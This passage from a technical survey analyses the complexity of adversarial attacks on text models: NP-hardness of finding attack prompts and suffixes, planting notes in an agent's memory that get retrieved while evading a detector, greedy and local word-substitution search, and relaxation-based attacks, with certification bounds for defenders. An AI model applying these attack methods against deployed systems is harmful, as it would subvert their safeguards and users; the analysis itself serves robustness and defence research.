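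The proof uses only one query and one answer, so the problem is hard even when the prompt has to work for only one task. The proof is therefore relevant to suffix attacks, which often have a single prompt and a single target. Yu and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete when the model always picks its most probable next token and must reproduce the answer exactly.

### Why the length bound matters

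The limit on prompt length puts the problem in NP. A proposed prompt is a short proof only if the model can process it in polynomial time, which is impossible if the prompt is exponentially long.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and output one number, and ask whether any text makes the output 1. With no limit on the text's length, the problem is undecidable for the class of models they consider, so no algorithm answers it correctly for every model in the class. With a limit, the difficulty depends on how the limit is written. If it is written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 marks, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, where 1,000 takes only ten digits, the allowed texts can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. The problem is then complete for NEXPTIME,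 the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

Sälzer and colleagues' hardness proofs assume that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. The proofs don't settle whether the problem is also hard with softmax, the smooth weighting that real models use. Yu and colleagues' construction uses softmax.

When the suffix length is fixed at 20 tokens, the number of candidates is the vocabulary size to the power of 20. This is polynomial in the vocabulary size, so NP-hardness doesn't apply, but there are still far too many suffixes to try.

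### An argument from lattices

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, offers another hardness proof, this one for attacks on AI agents that store notes and later retrieve those whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to a query's. An attacker plants a note and edits its tokens until the similarity is high enough for retrieval but too low to alert a detector. Gowda argues that finding such an edit is NP-hard because it contains the closest-vector problem, which is to find the whole-number combination of given basis vectors that lies nearest a target vector.

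In the construction, each token's embedding is one of the basis vectors, and the encoder adds up the embeddings of the tokens present. A token is either present or absent, so its coefficient is 1 or 0, but the closest-vector problem allows any whole number, including negative ones. With basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and target (3, −2), the closest-vector problem has an exact solution, which is three times the first vector minus twice the second. The tokens can produce only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the nearest of these, (1, 0), is about 2.8 from the target. Gowda acknowledges the restriction to 0 and 1 but still concludes that the token problem contains the general closest-vector problem, which doesn't follow because restricting a problem can make it easier.

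Replacing distance with cosine similarity adds a second mismatch, because cosine ignores length. For the target (5, 5), the sum (1, 1) has a perfect cosine of 1 although it is about 5.7 away.

Exact search is still NP-hard, because the proof can use subset sum instead of the closest-vector problem. Suppose four tokens have the embeddings (3, 0), (5, 0), (9, 0) and (14, 0), a fifth has the embedding (0, 1), and the query's vector points along (13, 1). A note then reaches a cosine of exactly 1 only if it contains the fifth token and the first coordinates of its other tokens add up to 13. However, subset sum is hard only when the numbers are enormous, so this proof has the same limitation.

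### Continuous search is also hard

Searching over continuous inputs is also NP-hard, so the hardness does not depend on the tokens being discrete. The proofs concern networks built from ReLUs, units that output $\max(0, z)$. *Reluplex* (2017) includes a proof that, for such networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given ranges produces an output within given ranges.

The reduction is again from 3-SAT. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the values of a clause's literals, ReLUs can compute

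$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if any literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up these values for all clauses shows whether the formula is satisfied. Continuous inputs allow a cheat, however. If every variable is set to 0.5, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true.

*Reluplex* therefore adds a constraint meant to force each input $x$ to within a small $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1, requiring $\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. As printed, this constraint has no effect because every $x$ from 0 to 1 satisfies it, including 0.5. Requiring $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ to be at most $\varepsilon$ works because this expression is the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. With that change, the rest of the proof holds.

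Soltanalian's main construction needs no such constraint. In its network, a clause with one, two or three true literals adds 1/3 to the output, and a clause with none adds 0. Setting every variable to 0.5 makes each clause contribute −1/6, which is less than a clause with no true literals contributes. Soltanalian proves that rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the best continuous input is no better than the best discrete one.

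Each ReLU is either on or off, which brings discrete choices into a continuous problem. These choices divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that without ReLUs or other non-linear units, only a linear-programming problem would remain, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is hard because there can be so many regions. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), Froese, Grillo and colleagues consider networks with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ units in each hidden layer. For fixed $d$ and $\ell$, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units can already have about $7 \times 10^{20}$ regions. Froese and colleagues prove that checking the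 regions one by one is essentially the best possible method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 and have only four units per layer. Such a network can still be deep enough to encode a whole formula.

### Near-maximum inputs and noisy weights

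An attacker doesn't usually need the exact maximum. In the subset-sum example, a sum of 12 may be as good as 13. Even if the exact problem is NP-hard, a fast method might still always come close to the maximum, and ruling that out requires a separate kind of proof.

Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. This result is weaker than it sounds, because even an approximation within a factor of 1,000 must be zero when the maximum is zero and positive when the maximum is positive, however small. Computing such an approximation would therefore settle whether the network's output can ever be positive, which is already NP-hard to decide.

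For Soltanalian's network, even finding an input that gives more than 90% of the maximum output is NP-hard. A theorem by Johan Håstad implies that it is NP-hard to tell formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a formula with 60 clauses, the network's maximum is 20 in the first case and at most 18 in the second. A polynomial-time method that always found an input with more than 90% of the maximum output would therefore tell the two apart.

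This also applies to word substitution, because the network reaches its maximum when every input is 0 or 1. If each original word has embedding 0 and its only substitute has embedding 1, the attacker faces the same gap between 20 and 18. Even coming within 10% of the worst text is therefore NP-hard for some classifiers, so any guarantee for a fast method, such as those known for greedy search, must depend on assumptions about the model.

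In the subset-sum proof, a tiny error in each number can turn a "yes" into a "no", so these hard cases may depend on exact weights. Soltanalian tests whether they do by adding random noise to every weight and bias. The original values lie between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. Both the gap between the "yes" and "no" cases and the typical total effect of the noise grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level the gap stays larger. With 64 clauses, the noise leaves the correct answer unchanged with probability above 99.96%.

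Therefore, no exact method runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. This is closer to an average-case result than the other proofs, but it averages only over the noise, which is added to a worst-case network. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

### From constructed models to trained ones

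The proofs use specially constructed models, not trained ones. One classifier measures the distance to a target number, one transformer counts tokens, and the ReLU networks encode logical formulas in their weights. Yu and colleagues need a new transformer and vocabulary for every formula. The proofs establish that no fast method works for all models, but a particular model trained on film reviews could be much easier to search. Soltanalian notes that verification tools continue to improve in competitions, and that difficulty varies greatly between sets of networks. Yu and colleagues also limit their result to globally optimal prompts, so it doesn't cover gradient-based methods, which usually find only locally optimal ones.

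NP-hardness also doesn't explain why text is harder to attack than images, since both searches are NP-hard in the worst case. Projected gradient descent still works on images, and the repeated restarts run by Mądry and colleagues suggest that gradients can reliably increase the loss of trained image networks. Whether a search over tokens works similarly well on trained language models is an empirical question.

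Exact search is feasible for small problems. If at most three words of a short text may change, a computer can run a small classifier on every allowed version, find the true worst case, and measure how far a faster method falls short of it.

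## When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Greedy search changes a text one word at a time, each time making the change that most raises the attack objective. With twenty words and eight substitutes for each, three greedy steps test 456 texts, while an exhaustive search tests 596,001. Greedy search can't be expected to always find the best text, because the full problem is NP-hard. But if the changes have diminishing returns, a 1978 theorem guarantees that greedy search achieves at least a fixed share of the largest possible gain.

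### Diminishing returns

Suppose a classifier has two detectors. Each reports its strongest response to any word in the text, and the score is the sum of the two reports. Both report 0 for the original text. The attacker can swap three words, each of which has one substitute:

| Swapped word | Response of first detector | Response of second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

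Swapping word 2 alone raises the score from 0 to 3. If the attacker has already swapped word 1, the score is 4, and swapping word 2 raises it only to 5.

A set function $f$ gives a value to every set of changes. It is submodular if a change never helps more when more changes are already in place:

$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } e \notin B.$$

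It is monotone if adding a change never lowers it.

With a limit of two changes, greedy search changes word 1 first, for 4 points, and then gains one more point from either of the others, for a total of 5. The best pair is words 2 and 3, which scores 6, so greedy search reaches 83% of the maximum.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved that for any monotone submodular function and any limit of $m$ changes, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain over the original text. At each step, adding all $m$ changes from the best solution would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because returns diminish, the gains from making each change alone add up to at least the gap, so one of them must close at least $1/m$ of it. Greedy search picks the change with the largest gain, so it closes at least as much. After $m$ steps, at most $(1-1/m)^m$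 of the original gap remains, which is 25% for two changes, 36% for twenty, and never more than $1/e$, about 37%.

According to *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018), no algorithm that evaluates $f$ only polynomially many times can guarantee more than $1-1/e$, or about 63%. That may not be enough for an attacker. If the original text gives the wrong label a probability of 5%, and the best set of changes raises it to 70%, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 46%. With two labels, greedy search could therefore fail even though a successful attack exists.

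### Two classifiers with a proof

Lei and colleagues define $f(S)$ as the highest score the target label can get from any choice of substitutes at the positions in $S$. The attacker may leave some of these positions unchanged, so $f$ is monotone for every classifier. Whether $f$ is submodular depends on the model, and they prove that it is for two simplified types.

The first is a convolutional network. It applies a set of filters to short windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response in the whole text, and adds up these maxima with weights. The theorem has several conditions:

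- The windows don't overlap.
- No output weight is negative.
- The activation function, which each filter applies to its raw response, never decreases.
- Every permitted swap raises the response of every filter or leaves it unchanged.
- The network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

The two-detector example is a network of this kind. A new response raises a filter's maximum only by the amount by which it exceeds the current maximum. As the attacker makes more swaps, the maximum can only rise, so the excess can only shrink. Adding up the filters' maxima with non-negative weights preserves this property, whereas a negative weight would reverse it.

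However, the theorem can fail when a word has more than one substitute. Suppose there are three detectors that all start at 0. Word 1 has two substitutes, with responses (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1.5). Words 2 and 3 have one substitute each, with responses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If only word 1 may change, the best score is 2. If word 2 may change too, the best score rises to 2.5, because the attacker now prefers word 1's other substitute. Words 1 and 3 together also give 2.5, but all three give 3.5. Word 2 therefore adds 0.5 when word 1 is available and 1 when words 1 and 3 both are. The proof doesn't account for the fact that the best substitute for one word can depend on which other words may change.

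A window of several words causes a similar problem. If two swaps each add 1 to a filter's response in one window, and the filter's response in another window is already 1.5, the first swap gains nothing and the second gains 0.5.

Lei and colleagues' other theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a hidden state after each one. Here the state is a single number:

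$$h_t = \phi(w\,h_{t-1} + c_t), \qquad \text{score} = y\,h_T,$$

where $c_t$ is the contribution of the word read at step $t$, including a constant. The theorem requires that $w$ and $y$ be positive and that the activation $\phi$ be non-decreasing and concave, so that its slope never increases.

Suppose $\phi$ is the square root, $w = y = 1$, and the state starts at 0. A two-word text with contributions 0 and 0 scores 0. Raising the first contribution to 1 raises the score by 1. If the second contribution is already 3, the score is 1.73, and the same change raises it by only 0.27, to 2. A swap raises the later states to where $\phi$ is flatter, so other swaps have less effect. This proof does allow several substitutes per word. Each word affects the score only through its contribution, a single number, so the substitute with the largest contribution is best whatever the other words are.

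Few practical networks meet these conditions. ReLU, a common activation, is not concave, and S-shaped activations are concave only for positive inputs. Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network with three-word windows and dropout, and a recurrent network with 512 hidden units. Their success rates are therefore evidence that the search works in practice, but not a test of the theorems. Earlier guarantees rely on a related condition, that all the classifier's parameters be non-negative, which *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes as unrealistic.

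### The search inside the set function

The 63% guarantee assumes that the algorithm can evaluate $f$, but evaluating $f(S)$ is itself a search over combinations of substitutes. Five positions with nine options each give 59,049 combinations. To choose the fifth position in a twenty-word text, exact greedy search has to compare 16 such sets, which means checking almost 945,000 texts. If $S$ contains every position, computing $f(S)$ means solving the full word-substitution problem. *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint* (2018) notes that most theory about greedy search assumes a fast way to find the best next step.

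Orsini and colleagues' greedy algorithm includes an inner search that tries each new change with different combinations of the earlier ones. They report that the computation this requires rises drastically with the number of features. Simpler greedy attacks skip the inner search and never revisit a substitute after choosing it.

In the three-detector example, exact greedy search reaches 2, then 2.5, then the maximum of 3.5. The simpler version gives word 1 the substitute (1, 1, 0) and scores 2. Swapping words 2 and 3 then adds nothing, because the first two detectors already report 1. It ends with 57% of the maximum, less than the theorem's 63%.

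### One substitute per position

The simpler version has its own guarantee. We can treat each substitute, rather than each position, as an element the attacker may choose, with at most one from each position's list. This constraint is a partition matroid, a special case of the matroid constraints studied in optimisation. It remains a matroid if the total number of changes is also limited.

For monotone submodular functions under a matroid constraint, plain greedy search guarantees only half of the maximum. This bound appears in *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) and in Feldman and Ward's *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026). An example with two positions comes close to it. Suppose the first position has substitutes with responses (0, 1.01) and (1, 0), and the second has one with (0,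 1). Greedy search first takes (0, 1.01), which scores 1.01, and the second position then adds nothing. Choosing (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 2.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, formulate word substitution with this constraint of one choice per position, but claim a guarantee of $1-1/e$ (about 63%) for plain greedy search. They cite the 1978 theorem, which applies to a limit on the number of changes and doesn't cover this constraint. The two-position example satisfies their assumptions, yet greedy search reaches only 50.5% of the optimum there.

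A later algorithm, continuous greedy, does recover $1-1/e$. It starts every substitute at probability 0 and then, in small steps, raises the probability of the substitute with the largest expected gain at each position. A procedure called pipage rounding, which *Submodular Stochastic Probing on Matroids* (2013) describes, then turns the probabilities into a definite choice. In the two-position example, (0, 1.01) leads at first. As the second position's substitute becomes more probable, the expected gain from (0, 1.01) falls, and within a few steps (1, 0) overtakes it. The disadvantage is that estimating expected gains takes many runs of the classifier on randomly drawn texts.

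Greedy search often does much better than its worst case. One explanation is curvature, $c$, the largest fraction of its gain that a swap can lose when other swaps are also made. If every swap keeps at least 80% of the gain it has on its own, $c$ is at most 0.2. Plain greedy search then guarantees $1/(1+c)$ of the best possible value, or 83%, and continuous greedy guarantees $(1-e^{-c})/c$, or 91%.

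### Tests on trained models

These results still assume diminishing returns, which trained models rarely have. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample for BERT, trained to label film reviews, and the sentence "I love this movie". The attacker tries to raise the probability of the label "negative":

| Text | Probability of "negative", per million |
|---|---|
| I love this movie | 24.32 |
| I get this movie | 27.24 |
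| I love this cinema | 26.64 |
| I get this cinema | 31.41 |

Replacing "love" with "get" adds 2.92 per million in the original sentence but 4.77 per million once "cinema" has replaced "movie". These probabilities are tiny, so neither swap comes close to flipping the label.

Part of the effect comes from measuring gains in probability. Suppose two swaps each add 2 to the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds start at −4. The probability rises from 1.8% to 11.9% and then to 50%, so the second swap raises it far more than the first. But the BERT example also violates diminishing returns on the log-odds scale, since "get" raises the probability by 12% of its value in one sentence and by 18% in the other.

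*HydraText* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a second example but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The text is "arguably the year's silliest movie", and $f$ is the probability that BERT gives to the wrong label. Replacing "silliest" with "weirdest" raises $f$ from 0.0041 to 0.0322, a gain of 0.0281. If "probably" has already replaced "arguably", the same swap raises $f$ from 0.0020 to 0.0044, a gain of 0.0024. Returns diminish here, but the paper prints the two differences the wrong way round and concludes that returns grow. The example does show that $f$ isn't monotone when the attacker has to keep every chosen swap, because replacing "arguably" with "probably" lowers $f$ from 0.0041 to 0.0020.

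Liu and colleagues' paper on local search provides stronger evidence. They checked 100 texts from each of three datasets, using a different type of model for each dataset, and found a submodular objective for only one of the 300. The test is strict, since a single violation of any size fails it. The result shows that the guarantee almost never applies as stated, but not how badly greedy search performs.

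Returns can grow because some words matter only together. Suppose a classifier detects mentions of death, and the sentence "He hit the pail" can be changed by substituting "kicked" for "hit" and "bucket" for "pail". Either swap alone leaves the sentence literal, but both together produce an idiom for dying. Since neither swap alone brings a gain, greedy search will choose any other change that brings even a small one. If it then reaches the limit on changes, it misses the idiom.

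The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ measures how severe such interactions are. It is the largest number, up to 1, for which the separate gains of any group of changes add up to at least $\gamma$ times their joint gain. For the idiom it is 0. For the two BERT swaps, the separate gains are 2.92 and 2.32 and the joint gain is 7.09, so the ratio is 0.74. When the number of changes is limited, greedy search reaches at least $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the maximum, or 52% for $\gamma = 0.74$. The ratio for a whole text can be much lower, because it depends on the worst group of changes.

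When each position can take only one substitute, even this weaker guarantee disappears. Feldman and Ward prove that for every $\gamma$ below 1, greedy search can get an ever smaller share of the maximum as the number of available swaps grows. In their construction, one position has two possible substitutes. Greedy search takes the first because it gains twice as much at the start, but this rules out the second, which would have made all the later swaps more valuable. The share falls slowly; for $\gamma = 0.5$, their formula gives 41% with 200 available swaps and 17% with a million. A randomised version of greedy search does have a fixed guarantee, $(1+1/\gamma)^{-2}$, but this is only 11% for $\gamma = 0.5$.

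### Local search

Local search can undo earlier choices. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues starts from the original text and at each step considers replacing an unchanged word, restoring an original word, or exchanging one substitute for another. It makes the change that raises the objective most and stops when no change raises it. With twenty positions and eight substitutes each, every step tests 160 texts. If the substitutes left unchosen at the end include at most one per position, the algorithm also tests the text that uses all of them and returns the better of the two texts.

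Let $V$ be the set of all substitutes, $S$ the set where the search stops, and $C$ the best possible set. For a non-negative submodular function, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$2f(S) + f(V \setminus S) \ge f(C),$$

so either $S$ or its complement reaches at least a third of the maximum. If some position has more than two substitutes, the complement contains two words for one position and isn't a valid text. They set its value to 0, which improves the guarantee to one half.

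That last step conflicts with the assumption that $f$ is submodular. Suppose one position has three substitutes, and the first alone has a value of 0.4. Adding the third to the first makes the text invalid, so the value drops to 0. If the set already contains the first two, it is already invalid, and adding the third leaves its value at 0. The marginal return of the third substitute therefore rises from $-0.4$ to 0 as the set grows, which submodularity rules out. The guarantee of one half still holds if $f$ is monotone and one can assign values to the invalid sets that preserve diminishing returns.

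For other functions, the theorem has a correction term, which lowers the guarantee when swaps reinforce one another. Liu and colleagues computed the guarantee for BERT on one sentence from a film review. The guaranteed value was close to 0.5, about where the label flips, and the search nearly reached the true maximum. But computing the guarantee required testing every version of the sentence, so it can't replace an exhaustive search.

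In experiments, local search replaced the original search method of five published attacks, in 26 combinations of attack, dataset and model. It had a higher success rate than the original method in 25 of them. Against BERT on short film reviews, it raised TextFooler's success rate from 78.6% to 92.9%, but used 614 model calls per text instead of 128. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded 74.7% of the time with 246 calls, while a particle swarm, which evolves many candidate texts at once, succeeded 72.8% of the time with 2,931 calls.

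Little of this improvement comes from being able to undo choices. In six of the combinations, Liu and colleagues also ran plain greedy search, which tests every available swap at each step but never reverses one. Its success rate was within a percentage point of local search's in five of them. In the sixth, BERT on longer film reviews, greedy search succeeded 91.2% of the time and local search 94.2%. TextFooler's search is also greedy, but it ranks the words by importance only once and works through them in that order.

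Adversarial examples from a better search were also somewhat more useful for training. Liu and colleagues retrained a film-review classifier on adversarial examples and then attacked it again with local search. The attack's success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points when the training examples came from local search, and by 5.5 points when they came from PWWS, a ranked greedy search.

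## What a relaxation is and how its looseness is measured

A search can follow a gradient through weighted averages of tokens, though not from one text to the next. Several kinds of attack therefore solve a continuous problem over these averages first and then convert the solution back into text. The continuous optimum may score higher than any real text, and the converted text may score far lower than the best real text.

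### Gap and rounding loss

Let $X$ be the finite set of allowed texts and $f$ the attack objective. A relaxation replaces $X$ with a continuous set $C$ that contains it, and $f$ with a function $F$ that is defined on all of $C$ and equals $f$ on real texts. Usually each position holds a soft token, which is a weighted average of the embeddings of the permitted tokens. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they lie in the probability simplex, the set of all probability distributions over those tokens, whose corners are the one-hot vectors. The soft tokens fill the convex hull of the embeddings.

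Every real text also belongs to $C$, so the continuous maximum can't be lower than the real one. The relaxation gap is the difference:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{z \in C} F(z) - \max_{x \in X} f(x) \;\ge\; 0$$

*Discrete graphical models* (2020), which deals with assigning labels to linked variables, calls a relaxation tight when its optimal value equals that of the original problem. *Submodular Functions* (Dughmi, 2009) instead divides one maximum by the other and calls the ratio the integrality gap. For attacks, a difference is more convenient than a ratio because their objectives are often negative or zero.

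In the subset-sum example, with the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the score $-(\text{sum}-13)^2$, the best real texts score −1. With soft tokens, the attacker can keep all of the 9 and four fifths of the 5, which gives $9 + 4 = 13$ and a score of 0, so the gap is 1.

Rounding turns a continuous solution $z$ into a real text $r(z)$, and the rounding loss is $F(z) - f(r(z))$. Rounding the four fifths up to 1 gives a sum of 14 and a loss of 1. If $z$ is a continuous optimum, the rounding loss is at least as large as the gap and can be much larger. For example, keeping 13/31 (about 0.42) of every word also gives a sum of 13, but rounding to the nearest whole number sets every weight to 0. This swaps out all four words, giving a score of −169 and a rounding loss of 169.

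From other starting points, rounding can even raise the score. Keeping 0.6 of the 14 and nothing else gives a sum of 8.4 and a score of about −21. Rounding the 0.6 up to 1 raises the score to −1.

### Linear, convex and concave scores

How loose a relaxation is, and how hard it is to solve, depends on the shape of the score over the hull.

Suppose first that the score is linear, such as the sum of the four numbers. A soft token then contributes the weighted average of its tokens' contributions, which can't exceed the largest of them. Choosing the best token at each position solves both the relaxed and the real problem, so the relaxation is exact and easy to solve.

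A convex score curves upwards, so its value at a weighted average of points is at most the weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of corners, so no point scores higher than the best corner, and the gap is again zero. Hemmecke, Köppe and colleagues (2009), in *Nonlinear Integer Programming*, use this property to solve some convex maximization problems efficiently, but such problems are still hard in general. For example, the max-cut score $\sum |x_i - x_j|$, which counts linked pairs with exactly one changed word, is convex, so its relaxation is exact but still NP-hard to solve.

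Gradients can fail here even with only four words, linked in a ring 1–2–3–4–1. Changing words 1 and 3 gives the maximum score of 4. Changing words 1 and 2 gives a score of 2, and no small adjustment of the weights raises it, so a search that takes small uphill steps stops there.

For a concave (dome-shaped) score, climbing works because any point that no small step can improve is a maximum over the whole hull. But that maximum can lie between the corners, as in the subset-sum example, and the gap between its score and the best real text's score can be arbitrarily large. If a single word carries the number 26 and the target is 13, including half the word scores 0, while the two real texts, with and without the word, both score −169. Relaxing an NP-hard problem of this kind makes the continuous problem easy to solve, but it is still hard to round the solution to a good real text.

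For any $f$, there is a concave function with no gap. Dughmi describes the concave closure, which is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below $f$ at the real choices. Its maximum equals the maximum of $f$ over those choices, and it has no false peaks. But computing its value at a given point is NP-hard, even when $f$ is a max-cut score.

Trained networks fit none of these cases. A single layer of ReLUs gives a convex score if every output weight is positive, but a unit with a negative weight contributes a concave term. Trained networks have weights of both signs and many layers, so the gap may not be zero and the climb may not succeed. Geisler and colleagues found that, for language models, effective discrete prompts are much harder to obtain than relaxed ones.

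### Average embedding and average loss

Given a probability distribution over tokens at each position, the loss can be computed in two ways. One is to average the embeddings and run the model once on the resulting soft tokens. The other is to draw a real token at each position, run the model on the resulting text, and average the loss over many draws. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) starts from the average over draws, then replaces it with losses computed on soft tokens to get a gradient.

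The score at the average embedding and the average score over draws can differ a lot. Suppose the attacker always keeps the 9, keeps the 5 with probability 0.8, and swaps out the other words. The average embedding gives a sum of 13 and a score of 0. Individual draws give a sum of 14 with probability 0.8 and 9 otherwise, so the average score is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times (-16) = -4$. For a concave score, the average over draws is never higher than the score at the average embedding. For a convex score it is never lower, and for a linear score the two are equal.

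The average over draws has no relaxation gap for any model, and the proof is short. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, with independent draws at the $n$ positions. The average score is

$$G(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \sum_{x \in X} f(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i).$$

Hold every distribution fixed except the one at position $i$. Then

$$G = \sum_v p_i(v)\, g_i(v),$$

where $g_i(v)$ is the average score when position $i$ holds $v$ and the other tokens are still random. This is linear in $p_i$. It is also a weighted average of the values $g_i(v)$, so at least one token has $g_i(v) \ge G$. Giving that token probability 1 doesn't lower the average. Doing the same at each position in turn produces a real text that scores at least as much as the average did at the start. If the start was the best possible set of distributions, the text is also optimal, so the gap is zero.

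When each choice is on or off, Dughmi calls $G$ the multilinear extension of $f$. *An Analytic 0.48-Approximation for Non-Monotone k-Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2026) uses a version with several possible labels for each element, which correspond to the possible tokens at each position. Lê-Huu and Paragios (2018), in *Continuous Relaxation of MAP Inference*, prove that the relaxation is tight when each variable has its own probability simplex.

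### Rounding without loss

The procedure in the proof is known as the method of conditional expectations. Start the subset-sum example with every word kept with probability 13/31. The average score is −75.7, although the score at the average embedding is 0. Going through the words in order gives:

| Word's number | Average score if kept | Average score if swapped out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −76.6 | −75.1 | swap out |
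| 5 | −70.2 | −78.7 | keep |
| 9 | −94.9 | −52.3 | swap out |
| 14 | −36 | −64 | keep |

The final text has a sum of 19 and scores −36. That is better than the starting average, as proved, and much better than the −169 from rounding each probability to the nearest whole number. It is still far from the best text, because the method guarantees only that the average won't fall.

Bu, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Prevalent Conditions in Unsupervised Combinatorial Optimization*, improve the result by considering all positions at every step and fixing the one that helps most, until no single change helps. From the same start, their method first swaps out the 14 and then keeps the 9. The average rises to −62.5, −8.7, −7.3 and finally −1, the true maximum. In general, their method guarantees only that no single change can improve the final solution.

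*Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation* (2022) shows that, for minimisation, rounding loses nothing if the relaxed function is concave in each variable separately, even if the function isn't an average over draws. For an attacker who maximises, the matching condition is that the score is convex in the weights at each position while the others stay fixed. A trained network that takes soft tokens as input is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

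A zero gap also doesn't make the average easy to maximise. $G$ is linear in each position's distribution but not in all of them together, because it multiplies probabilities. Take two positions that can each hold token A or token B, with a score of 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of A at the two positions,

$$G = p(1-q) + q(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial p} = 1-2q, \qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial q} = 1-2p.$$

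At $p = q = 1/2$, the average score is 1/2 and both derivatives are zero, so gradient ascent doesn't move. The point is not a maximum, because raising $p$ by 0.1 and lowering $q$ by 0.1 gives 0.52, and continuing in that direction leads to a score of 1. The method of conditional expectations reaches 1 from the same point by fixing one token at a time. Fixing the first token as A leaves the average at 1/2, and choosing B for the second then raises it to 1. This problem is max-cut with a single link, and *Erdos Goes Neural* (2020) introduces the method with max-cut and fair coin flips.

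In larger problems, gradient methods can also stop at poor solutions that aren't flat points of this kind. Lê-Huu and Paragios tried projected gradient descent and a related method on their tight relaxation and found that poor local optima were a serious problem for both.

Computing $G$ exactly is also hard. With nine options at each of twenty positions, the average is a sum over about $10^{19}$ texts. Some objectives have a shortcut. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Congruence Decomposition with Neural Block Solvers for Large-Scale PCI Assignment*, assign identity numbers to the cells of a mobile network to reduce interference. Interference adds up over pairs of cells, so its average depends only on the probabilities for each pair, and rounding by conditional expectations takes little computation. There is no such shortcut for a language model, so an attacker has to estimate the averages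 from sampled texts, and a wrong estimate can lead to a choice that lowers the true average.

### Errors with other causes

An attack that only considers real texts can still fail because its estimates are wrong. A local linear estimate uses the gradient at the current text to predict the effect of a swap. Suppose the attacker has kept only the 9, so the score is −16 and its gradient with respect to the sum is 8. Restoring the 14 is estimated to raise the score by $8 \times 14 = 112$, but it actually brings the sum to 23 and lowers the score by 84. Restoring the 3 is estimated to raise the score by 24 and actually raises it by 15. An attacker who relies on these estimates would therefore choose the harmful swap.

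Lei and colleagues show that choosing the best set of swaps by such estimates takes only polynomial time, because each swap's estimated effect is independent of the others. They explain that the result can be poor because the gradient describes the function only near the current text, the embeddings of synonyms may be far apart, and ReLUs make the function non-smooth.

Bias in a gradient estimator is a different problem from a relaxation gap. An estimator is biased if its average over many random draws differs from the true gradient, so drawing more samples doesn't remove the error. Suppose the attacker keeps the 14 with probability $p$ and has swapped out the other words. The average score over draws is $-169 + 168p$, which has a slope of 168 everywhere, so $p$ should rise to 1. At $p = 0.95$, the average embedding gives a sum of 13.3, and the slope of the score there is −8.4. Using this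 slope to maximise the average score would lower $p$, even though the average score has no relaxation gap.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is an approximation and that sampled texts may not fool the classifier even after the optimisation succeeds. They therefore draw several texts and test each one until one succeeds.

### Bounds on the worst case

For an attacker, a loose relaxation mainly wastes time. The model's score on any real text is a lower bound on the worst case, however the attacker found the text. A score on soft tokens isn't a bound in either direction unless the search has found the maximum over $C$. In the subset-sum example, taking 0.6 of the 14 scores about −21, which is below the real maximum of −1, while taking all of the 9 and 0.8 of the 5 scores 0, which is above it.

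A defender who wants a certificate, a proof that no allowed text fools the model, needs an upper bound on the scores of allowed texts. The maximum over $C$ is such a bound, and so is any number known to be at least as large. If the model errs only when the score exceeds 0.5, the relaxed maximum of 0 is enough to prove that the model is safe. If the threshold is −0.5 instead, the model is still safe because no real text scores more than −1, but the relaxed maximum is too high to prove it. Jia and colleagues note that a model can be robust even when the certificate fails.

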